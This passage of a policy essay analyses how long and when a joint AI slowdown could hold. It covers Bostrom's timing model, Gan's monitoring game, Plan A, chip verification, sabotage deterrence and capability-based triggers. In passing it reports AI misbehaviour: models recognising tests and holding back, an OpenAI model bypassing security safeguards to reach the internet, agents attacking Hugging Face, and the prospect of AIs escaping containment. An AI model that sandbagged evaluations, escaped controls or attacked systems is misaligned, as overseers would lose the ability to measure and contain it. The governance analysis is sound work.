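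A single holder of superintelligence is dangerous because nobody can stop it. Under the unilateralist's curse, going from ten actors to one cuts the risk from 40% to 5% only if that one is as careful and public-spirited as each of the ten. If being the sole holder made an actor 40% likely to do something terrible, the risk would be no lower than with ten. It might well be that likely, because the curse assumes that actors care about the common good, and a sole holder could profit from acts that hurt everyone else. Katzke and Futerman's warning about the few people in charge of a superintelligence applies whether they work for a company, a government or an international body. Spreading the capability among several actors also protects against failure. As Gul notes, China would stay at the frontier even if one or two of its companies stumbled. The same resilience makes dangerous development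 harder to stop.

The number of systems can be kept small without giving one person or government control of them. Suppose ten governments owned a single project, and any dangerous step needed the approval of three. If each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance of that step going ahead would be about 1%, compared with 40% if one approval were enough. Good steps would almost always be approved, because three approvals out of ten are easy to get when most governments judge correctly. But if all ten relied on the flawed safety test described earlier, requiring three approvals would reduce the risk only from 10% to 9.5%. Each government would therefore need its own tests and experts as well as its own vote.

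## When should a joint slowdown start, and how long can it last?

If the number of developers near the danger point doubles every year, today's few leaders have good reason to make an agreement soon. That doesn't mean they should stop work as soon as they sign it. Voters and shareholders will tolerate a slowdown for only so long. If two governments pause in 2027 and superintelligence turns out to have been fifteen years away, that tolerance may run out before the slowdown is needed. But if they wait for unmistakable signs of danger, they may have only months to negotiate, set up inspections and stop.

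Since nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, governments could easily start a slowdown too early or too late. The best starting date depends on when extra time would reduce the danger most, and the best length depends partly on how long rivals can hold each other to the agreement.

### When waiting is worth it

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 years. A launch with probability x of killing everyone then raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be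 33%.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. In the next version of the model, 2.5% of people die each year until the launch, and the risk of a failed launch falls by a fixed percentage each year. Let p be the current risk and r the rate at which it falls. Let m₀ be the death rate before a successful launch (0.025) and m₁ the rate afterwards (about 0.0007). Waiting stops being worthwhile when

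p(m₀ + r) = m₀ − m₁

The right-hand side represents the deaths during the wait that superintelligence would have prevented. On the left, pr is the fall in risk, and pm₀ accounts for people who die while waiting but would have died in a failed launch anyway. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch. The waits in the table are Bostrom's, and the launch risks follow from his formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
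|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The acceptable risk depends on how quickly AI is becoming safer, not on how dangerous it was at the start. When safety research is very slow, the best choice in the model is to launch at a 69% risk of killing everyone, because waiting would save so few lives. When research is very fast, a short wait is enough. The longest waits occur when research moves at a moderate speed and the starting risk is high.

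Other assumptions move the date by a few years. If the starting risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait rises to 11.3 years, because distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4 years.

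### Why the model favours a short, late pause

Nobody can launch superintelligence today, so Bostrom divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until a system capable of AGI exists, and the second is a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work, and then to slow as they run out of easier ideas.

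In one of his eight scenarios, AGI becomes available in five years, and until then the risk falls by 10% a year. It then falls at an annual rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 10% for five years, and 2% after that. Assuming the same discounting, better life and aversion to gambling as in the earlier examples, the best pauses are as follows.

| Risk today | Best pause once AGI is available |
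|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 months |
| 20% | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 3.0 years |
| 99% | 4.9 years |

If the risk is 50% today, it falls to about 30% by the time AGI is available, 21% after another 3.6 months, and 15% after 1.3 years. Research then slows, and further waiting causes more deaths than it prevents.

Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in many of the scenarios because Bostrom assumes that research slows down at those points. Policymakers therefore can't use the model to decide how long a pause should be unless they already know how fast safety research will go on a system that doesn't exist yet.

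If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, the best choice in the model is often to get there fast. With a 20% risk today, the best plan is to skip the five years before AGI and then pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This is because a year spent studying the real system is more useful than a year spent preparing for it.

A change in ordinary death rates can matter more. If medicine cut them to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause in the 50% case would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1 years. Bostrom thinks this is unlikely to happen quickly because new treatments need long trials. He thinks systems close to AGI are more likely to raise death rates, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Higher death rates would shorten the best pause.

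He also considers what happens if nobody knows the risk, but people can test the system as they improve it. They then do best with a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date, though tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result. In the same scenario, with every risk level from 1% to 99% equally likely at first, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to 3.0 and lowers the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, because good results let people launch sooner, and the average risk rises slightly.

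In Bostrom's model, people can start the late pause whenever they like, but in reality they might miss their chance. Suppose the risk is 20% and governments can keep up a pause for only two years. If they pause now, while research lowers the risk by 10% a year, it falls to about 16%. If they pause once the real system exists, and research then lowers the risk by 50% a year, it falls to 5%. With these invented numbers, saving the pause for later is better unless there is at least a 75% chance that the later pause will never happen. If late research lowers the risk by only 20% a year, that threshold drops to 47%. Someone who expects very little warning, or expects that a government won't stop when AGI is in sight, therefore has a reason to want an early pause even if a late one would lower the risk more.

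### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again. Developers may move to less careful countries or continue in secret. An exemption for national security could shift the work from companies to armies. Chips and methods may keep improving while training stops, so that progress is explosive when training resumes. Governments might build an oppressive system to enforce the pause, or never lift it.

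These dangers depend on who does the pausing. A leading developer that uses up its lead on extra precautions needs no new bureaucracy, and its pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But the leaders are now only months apart, so such a pause would be short. A government moratorium can last longer, but it could also outlast its purpose. A worldwide ban leaves no country where development can continue. This makes a permanent halt more likely if governments enforce the ban well, and secret programmes more likely if they don't. Bostrom suggests that if the United States and China are closely matched, they could suspend large training runs for a limited time and let inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle.

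He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The reason, as the list shows, is that the formula treats a pause only as a delay.

### Who counts

The model includes only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that very long delays could be justified if one also counts future generations, whose existence may depend on the outcome. Suppose his formula is changed so that the planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year until superintelligence removes them. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, this planner would wait about 38 years, instead of 9.4, and launch at a risk of about 0.9%.

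Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where he answered critics. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that counting years of healthy life leaves out much of what living people want, including happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that he does discuss concern for children, which favours a later launch, but that people also love their parents, who have less time to wait. He left for a separate analysis the wish that humanity continue. He regards the model's moral view as only part of a more plausible one.

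Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, thought the assumptions settled the answer in advance. If only living people matter and only AI can make them nearly immortal, they should gamble almost everything on AI, and any earlier generation with a faint hope of immortality should have made a similar gamble. He also complained that the paper often states its conclusions without stating the condition they depend on. Bostrom pointed out that the subtitle limits the paper to "existing people", and that he had written earlier papers from the opposite point of view. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Habryka's point is stronger, because a government that gave even modest weight to humanity's survival could want a much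 longer pause than the model implies.

Another reader noted that the model omits outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, the 97% limit in the simplest calculation would fall to about 49%. Others asked why people couldn't extend their lives by safer means. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or in freezing the dead for later revival would justify a later launch. But he expected social obstacles to freezing and noted that longevity research has been slow.

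### Why time to respond runs out

Bostrom's model has one decision-maker and no cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how long two rival countries would have reason to keep to a pause. The answer depends on the *response window*, the time a country has to act on a rival's secret return to development before that return becomes decisive. In Gan's model, this window shrinks as the pause goes on, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms faced a fixed delay before they could see a breach.

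The leader starts six months ahead. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from what it learns from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader could pause alone for up to a year before losing its lead. In Gan's scenario, this would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. If both countries paused for two years, the chance would fall to 7%, provided that whichever country finished first also ended the danger from the other's project. If the other project continued to the end, the chance would be 79%.

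During a joint pause, both countries stop making AI more capable but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. The gap in capability stays the same, but the longer the pause lasts, the more chips the country that is behind can use if it cheats.

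Gan adds a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 1 if they race and 2.5 if both keep to the pause, before subtracting the cost of monitoring. If one country breaks the pause and its rival doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time and restarts, both are racing again and each gets 1.

If a country that cheats has a probability q of being caught in time, its expected payoff is 3.2 − 2.2q. This is less than the 2.5 it would get by not cheating when q is above about 32%, so a higher chance of detection than that is enough to deter it. If monitoring detects a secret advance at an average rate of m per month, the chance of detecting it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach the 32% threshold, mw must be at least 0.383.

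Monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Since a pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. The response window must be at least 0.383/m months, so it can't be shorter than 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Value of the pause after paying for enough monitoring |
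|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but monitoring would cost them more than the pause is worth, so both would rather race. A fixed inspection standard would fail sooner. Finding any breach within ten months is fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, when cheating takes only 8.6 months.

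### What moves the date

The two countries could extend the agreement by promising to do equal amounts of safety research and letting inspectors check that too. This would make a pause safer and more valuable, so both would be less tempted to cheat and would pay more for monitoring. Gan estimates this would extend the agreement to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would, on its own, extend it to month 31.8. After that, a 36-month pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up.

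| Change from the main example | Last month in which the countries would keep to the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
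| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

In the last case, the follower is still six months behind but does all its own research and could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible there too. The cost of monitoring may therefore determine whether close rivals can agree at all, while for unequal rivals it mainly affects how long the agreement lasts.

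The payoffs in the main example assume a milder danger than the rest of Gan's scenario. When he puts the scenario's own risks into the game, a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join it. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring deters the rival. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. By month 10.4, monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement can sustain itself only between those two dates. The game doesn't explain how the countries would get through the first six months, because it considers one review date at a time.

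A lower risk doesn't necessarily help. If racing at full speed carried a 25% risk in the underlying scenario instead of 75%, the threat to restart would be believable from the start, but a pause would be worth less. The countries would therefore pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

These dates come from an illustrative scenario, the same one Gan uses in his model of three competing laboratories, and are not forecasts. He chose the national payoffs and monitoring costs himself. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In his scenario, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, so the cheating wouldn't be decisive if only that final milestone mattered.

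The 32% standard is also low, because a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. Holding that figure to 10% would require six times as much monitoring, which in this example would cost more than the pause is worth from the first day. Gan's finding that the window shrinks is more robust. It held in every variation he tried that had a window at all, and doubling the full-speed race from 18 months to 36 barely changed the date.

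### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal for a joint slowdown. In its announcement, the group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

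The two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race. In *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, companies such as Anthropic and DeepSeek then keep training and selling models, but only in monitored data centres and below a shared capability limit, which both countries raise together. In 2035, when AI is about as good as the best human experts, the countries stop raising the limit. For about five years, huge numbers of these AIs work on making more advanced systems safe, inside data centres they can't escape from. Development resumes in 2040.

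Plan A therefore puts its full pause late, as Bostrom recommends, but makes it longer than he usually does. The lengths differ partly because the contributor expects the expert-level AIs to cure many diseases during the pause, possibly including cancer by 2035. If the AIs did, fewer people would die during the wait, and the best pause in Bostrom's 50% example would be 6.1 years, a little longer than Plan A's. If Bostrom is right that trials would delay new treatments, the best pause in his model would be much shorter.

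A competing proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop the advance of dangerous capabilities until development can proceed safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used in training and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using today's safe applications. This plan does not depend on governments stopping in time once AI reaches expert level, but it uses up political support sooner and gives safety researchers weaker systems to study.

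Plan A argues against waiting much beyond 2040, mainly on the grounds that the agreement is likely to weaken. Treaties break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Some chips will remain hidden, and their owners could use them to build a dangerous system. Chips and methods will also improve until a university laboratory could train such a system, and inspectors can't watch every laboratory. In the meantime, other dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics continue. Semafor reports that the plan has drawn criticism from accelerationists, who want faster progress and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

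A five-year pause is far longer than Gan's main example allows, because that example assumes that a cheat doubles its research capacity every year and needs only to overtake a frontier that has stopped advancing. Under Plan A, a cheat would have to gain a decisive advantage with a small stock of hidden chips, and could add few more because inspectors would also watch the chip factories. The AI Futures Project calculates that gaining this advantage would take more than a decade. In Gan's model too, the window would stop shrinking if the cheat's research capacity stopped growing. An agreement that controls new chips could therefore last much longer than one that only halts training.

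Plan A also makes its own task harder. Open research and a common limit on capability would make the two countries nearly equal, and Gan finds that equal rivals have less time to respond. If the agreement collapsed, many more developers would also know how to continue development.

### What inspectors would check

Plan A depends on chips because they are the hardest part of AI development to hide. Only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and large data centres use as much electricity as power stations produce. Inspectors would start with sales records and try to find every existing chip. The AI Futures Project thinks they could trace 98.5% of them. The two governments would then move those chips to approved sites, which each side's auditors could visit.

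*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes rules that would require chip factories, chip buyers and the data centres that house the chips to register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and data centres would have to be very secure against hackers.

Some verification could begin at once. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A more advanced method would verify each chip's location remotely. Inspectors would also need to distinguish permitted uses of the chips, such as answering customers' questions, from forbidden training. For this they could use functions built into the chips, devices that intercept data travelling between them, and sensors that measure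 physical signals from the hardware.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Gan's results suggest that monitoring this cheap would be very valuable, but the equipment isn't ready. In an early test, the hardware company Amodo Design needed about 24 hours to wipe the memory of one rack of machines in a way that others could verify, and more than 100 terabytes apparently survived. This matters to inspectors because a data centre could use leftover memory to continue forbidden work between checks.

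The contributor to Plan A expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to prepare. If superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving each year, there is a 36% chance that it will arrive before a two-year programme starting today is finished. Governments that want a late pause would therefore have to pay for inspection equipment, and agree on how to use it, long before the pause begins. This preparation costs far less than pausing early and is useful whenever the pause begins. It also reduces the danger of pausing too late, which was the main argument for pausing early.

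### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which countries don't try to gain dominance through AI because they know their rivals would sabotage the project. The sabotage would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

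Sabotage requires no treaty or trust, so it could start before negotiators had agreed on anything. But a country that relies on sabotage has to know how close its rival is to superintelligence. An attack that comes too early risks a war over a project that might have produced nothing dangerous for years, and one that comes too late may face a superintelligence that can defend itself.

Suppose a government looks one year ahead and considers a strike a quarter as bad as letting its rival reach superintelligence. It will strike if it thinks the rival has more than a 25% chance of getting there within the year. Suppose also that its forecasts for the rival match those the government in the second section made for superintelligence in general. Its first estimate would be 27.5%, so it would strike. After two quiet years the estimate would be 15%, and it would hold back. If AI had visibly sped up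 its own development in those two years, the estimate would be 29%, and it would strike. The rival's project could be the same in all three cases. The rival also can't easily tell what would provoke an attack, since that depends on another government's forecast.

Inspectors under an agreement have an easier task than saboteurs, because they can check whether a country is training a forbidden model without knowing how many months remain until superintelligence. A saboteur has to estimate that time from outside, while the rival has good reason to hide its progress and disperse its chips. Better methods may also be just as dangerous as more chips, and bombing can't destroy methods that researchers have already learned.

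Plan A combines the two approaches. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each side destroy the other's chips if the agreement failed. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz calls this a version of MAIM. In Gan's harsher case, a country that catches its rival cheating won't restart its own research because a race would probably end in catastrophe. Destroying the rival's chips could punish the cheating without starting a race. But the threat would have to be believable, and a government that is afraid to restart its own research may be just as afraid to attack a nuclear power.

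## Can commitments be tied to capabilities instead of dates?

A government that plans to sabotage a rival's project has to guess how many months the rival still needs. An agreement can avoid that guess by tying commitments to an ability, called a *capability trigger*, instead of a date. The parties decide now what each will do when a test shows that a model has that ability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without human help, and they continue as before until then.

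Suppose a dangerous ability has a 10% chance of appearing each year, and two governments can keep up a pause for only two years. If they pause today, there is only a 19% chance that the ability would otherwise have appeared in that time, so they will probably use up the pause before the systems most worth studying exist. If they instead agree to pause when a test detects the ability, the pause comes at the right time as long as the test works and both governments comply. Even a trigger that works only 25% of the time would do better than pausing today.

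### From a forecast to a test

OpenAI made an early commitment of this kind in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The charter's example of a typical condition was a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Because that is a forecast, two honest people could disagree about whether OpenAI had to act. By some of the forecasts in the second section, Anthropic may already meet the condition. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, or isn't careful enough to deserve help, and the charter doesn't appoint anyone else to decide.

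In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. The pause was meant for writing shared safety rules, but its length was not tied to how long that work would take.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying them to make later systems safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

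Karnofsky described an alternative to fixed dates in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an *if-then commitment*, a developer agrees to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delay release or development if they aren't. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help from it.

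Companies had already begun to write such rules for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without further protection. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The pledges were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

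### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem that affects any attempt to steer a new technology, now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. While the technology is young, people could easily change its course, but they can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time those effects are obvious, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubited that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer decisions they could later correct.

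Amodei's objection to the 2023 letter is about the risk of acting too early. The difficulty of acting late is visible in 2026, when AI companies have the backing of investors and customers and account for a share of the country's economic growth.

An if-then commitment lets people write a rule while restraint is easy and apply it once they know more, but they still have to foresee which ability will be dangerous in order to name it. If the company that wrote the rule can also rewrite it, the dilemma returns when the trigger is close, because that is when the company has the most to lose by keeping its promise.

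### What happened to the promises

Companies rewrote their rules, and several of the changes concern what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind noted in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

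Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its original policy had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. The third version of the policy dropped that promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead.

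There is a reasonable argument for clauses that let a developer drop its promise once a rival has broken its own. If a rival has already released a model that can help build a biological weapon, a second company adds little danger by releasing another, and it loses customers by holding back. But these clauses also let one careless developer release all the others from their promises. Suppose three developers each have an independent 10% chance of crossing a threshold without safeguards. The chance that all three end up without safeguards is 0.1% if their promises are unconditional, but about 27% if each promise lapses as soon as another developer breaks its own.

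The threat that the others will abandon their restraint might also make each developer more careful, as retaliation does in Fudenberg and Koh's models. In this example, the clauses would reduce the average number of unsafe developers only if they cut each developer's chance of breaking its promise from 10% to below about 3.5%. The threat may not deter a developer that much if it cares mainly about its own position.

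A condition can also work in the other direction, with each company promising to do more if the others do. Five companies could each promise a three-month wait that takes effect only when all five have signed, so none would fall behind by signing first. A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September called for roughly this, urging laboratories to negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties could verify. Its signatories also wanted laws, but expected AI to advance faster than legislators could act.

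### Can anyone measure the ability in time?

Under the best-known triggers so far, developers act when they can't rule out a dangerous capability. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, though it hadn't established that the model could do so. This rule is sensible when safeguards impose little burden, but if it required a year's halt, a company would have a strong reason to interpret the evidence as ruling out the danger.

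A warning threshold also has to leave time to respond, and a fixed threshold leaves less time as progress speeds up. Suppose the ability that a test measures doubles every four months, and the warning threshold is a quarter of the dangerous level. The ability will reach the dangerous level two doublings, or eight months, after it crosses the threshold. If evaluators test every three months and need another month to interpret the results, at least four months remain to act. If AI then starts to speed up its own development and the ability doubles every two months, the same threshold gives only four months' warning, and testing and interpretation could take all of that time.

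Developers could set the threshold lower, but that would cause more false alarms. They could also test more often, but frequent tests can still miss what a model can do. METR's researchers have found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A model may also score below its ability because its testers haven't found the right way to prompt it or because it recognises the test and holds back.

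The parties can apply a rule against using or selling a dangerous model by testing the finished model, but a rule against training one requires them to predict its abilities beforehand from its size and from earlier models. They would therefore still need some of the forecasting that triggers were meant to replace, although over months instead of decades.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met?

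Under the company frameworks, each company decides for itself, sometimes after consulting outsiders. Amodei makes such a pledge in his latest essay, where he says he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which no inspector can check.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block a model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that the company wanted compulsory tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. It also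 describes a scheme for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient.

That scheme could greatly reduce the chance that a dangerous model passes. Suppose five evaluators each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly passing such a model. If an agency assigns one of them, the chance of a wrong pass is 20%. If the company can approach all five and use the most favourable report, the chance is 67%.

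OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal gave far more detail on some parts, above all overriding state laws, than on how to measure capabilities, where to set the thresholds, or who would do the assessing. The rest of the plan depends on those three things, and policymakers would have to work out most of their details.

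### Restraint in 2026

The July employees' statement leaves open when to slow down. Its signatories wanted the *option* to buy time, and said that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to use it. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The think tank IFP later put the number of signatories above 1,300. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said he signed because the statement would help create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Building the tools early and deciding later how to use them is close to Collingridge's advice, since it commits nobody to a pause that may turn out to be pointless.

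By September Amodei no longer wanted to wait. He called for pacing the development of frontier AI because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI helping to build its successors. He proposed placing evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common limits among companies in democracies, then coordinating with authoritarian governments.

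His rivals agreed within hours but committed to little. Berkowitz reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", although his company had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Hassabis endorsed the direction but said the details needed work. None of them named a speed, a threshold or a date. The one concrete promise was to give evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting them.

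*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks.

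On 30 November, Anthropic announced several steps of its own. It delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, although Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. It also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Parekh adds that the pause will last until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

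The table separates what companies have done from what they have only proposed.

| Step | What sets it off | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delays training | A model's escape onto the internet | Done in September |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Done, with a successor released in November |
| Evaluators work inside the company | Nothing, since they are always there | Begun at Anthropic and promised by OpenAI |
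| Anthropic pauses general releases | Inadequate misuse classifiers | In force |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | Its leaders' judgement | In force until at least January |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | A model that advances the frontier | Adopted as an experiment |
| All frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days | A significantly more capable model | Proposed |
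| Government can block training or release | Dangerous test results, or capability that outruns safety | Proposed |
| Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Unproven safeguards at the next threshold | Proposed by OpenAI |

Of the steps companies have taken, only the 14-day wait begins automatically when a more capable model appears. An escape, bad test results or an executive's judgement led to the others. But no halt followed when METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Companies seem to have responded more to visible misbehaviour than to measured ability, though these are only a few cases from a few months.

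### A waiting period for stronger models

The proposed 60-to-90-day wait, which Häggström quotes in full, comes closest to a capability trigger for the whole industry. During that period, developers could use "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities" for safety and security work, but not to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding.

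A wait delays progress by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the older model. Suppose the older model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During the wait, the company does two-thirds of the work it could have done with the new model, so a 90-day wait delays progress by 30 days and a 14-day wait by less than five. In general, the delay is the wait multiplied by (1 − old speed ÷ new speed). The delay is close to zero if the new model is hardly better at research, and nearly as long as the wait if the new model is vastly better. The rule therefore slows development most when progress is most abrupt, and nobody has to predict when that will happen.

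Häggström considers Anthropic's own 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that if six more generations of models separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would delay it by 84 days, assuming no progress during them. At the speeds above, 14-day waits would delay it by 28 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by four to six months.

The rule depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. A developer could avoid it by improving its model in steps too small to count, even though ten steps of 10% each would make the model 2.6 times as capable. An agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had gone through a waiting period, but it would still need a scale for the comparison. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new scale based on perplexity, which normally measures how well a model predicts text. A general scale like that would make it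 harder to hide progress by doing badly on a single test, but it wouldn't show which dangerous abilities a model had gained.

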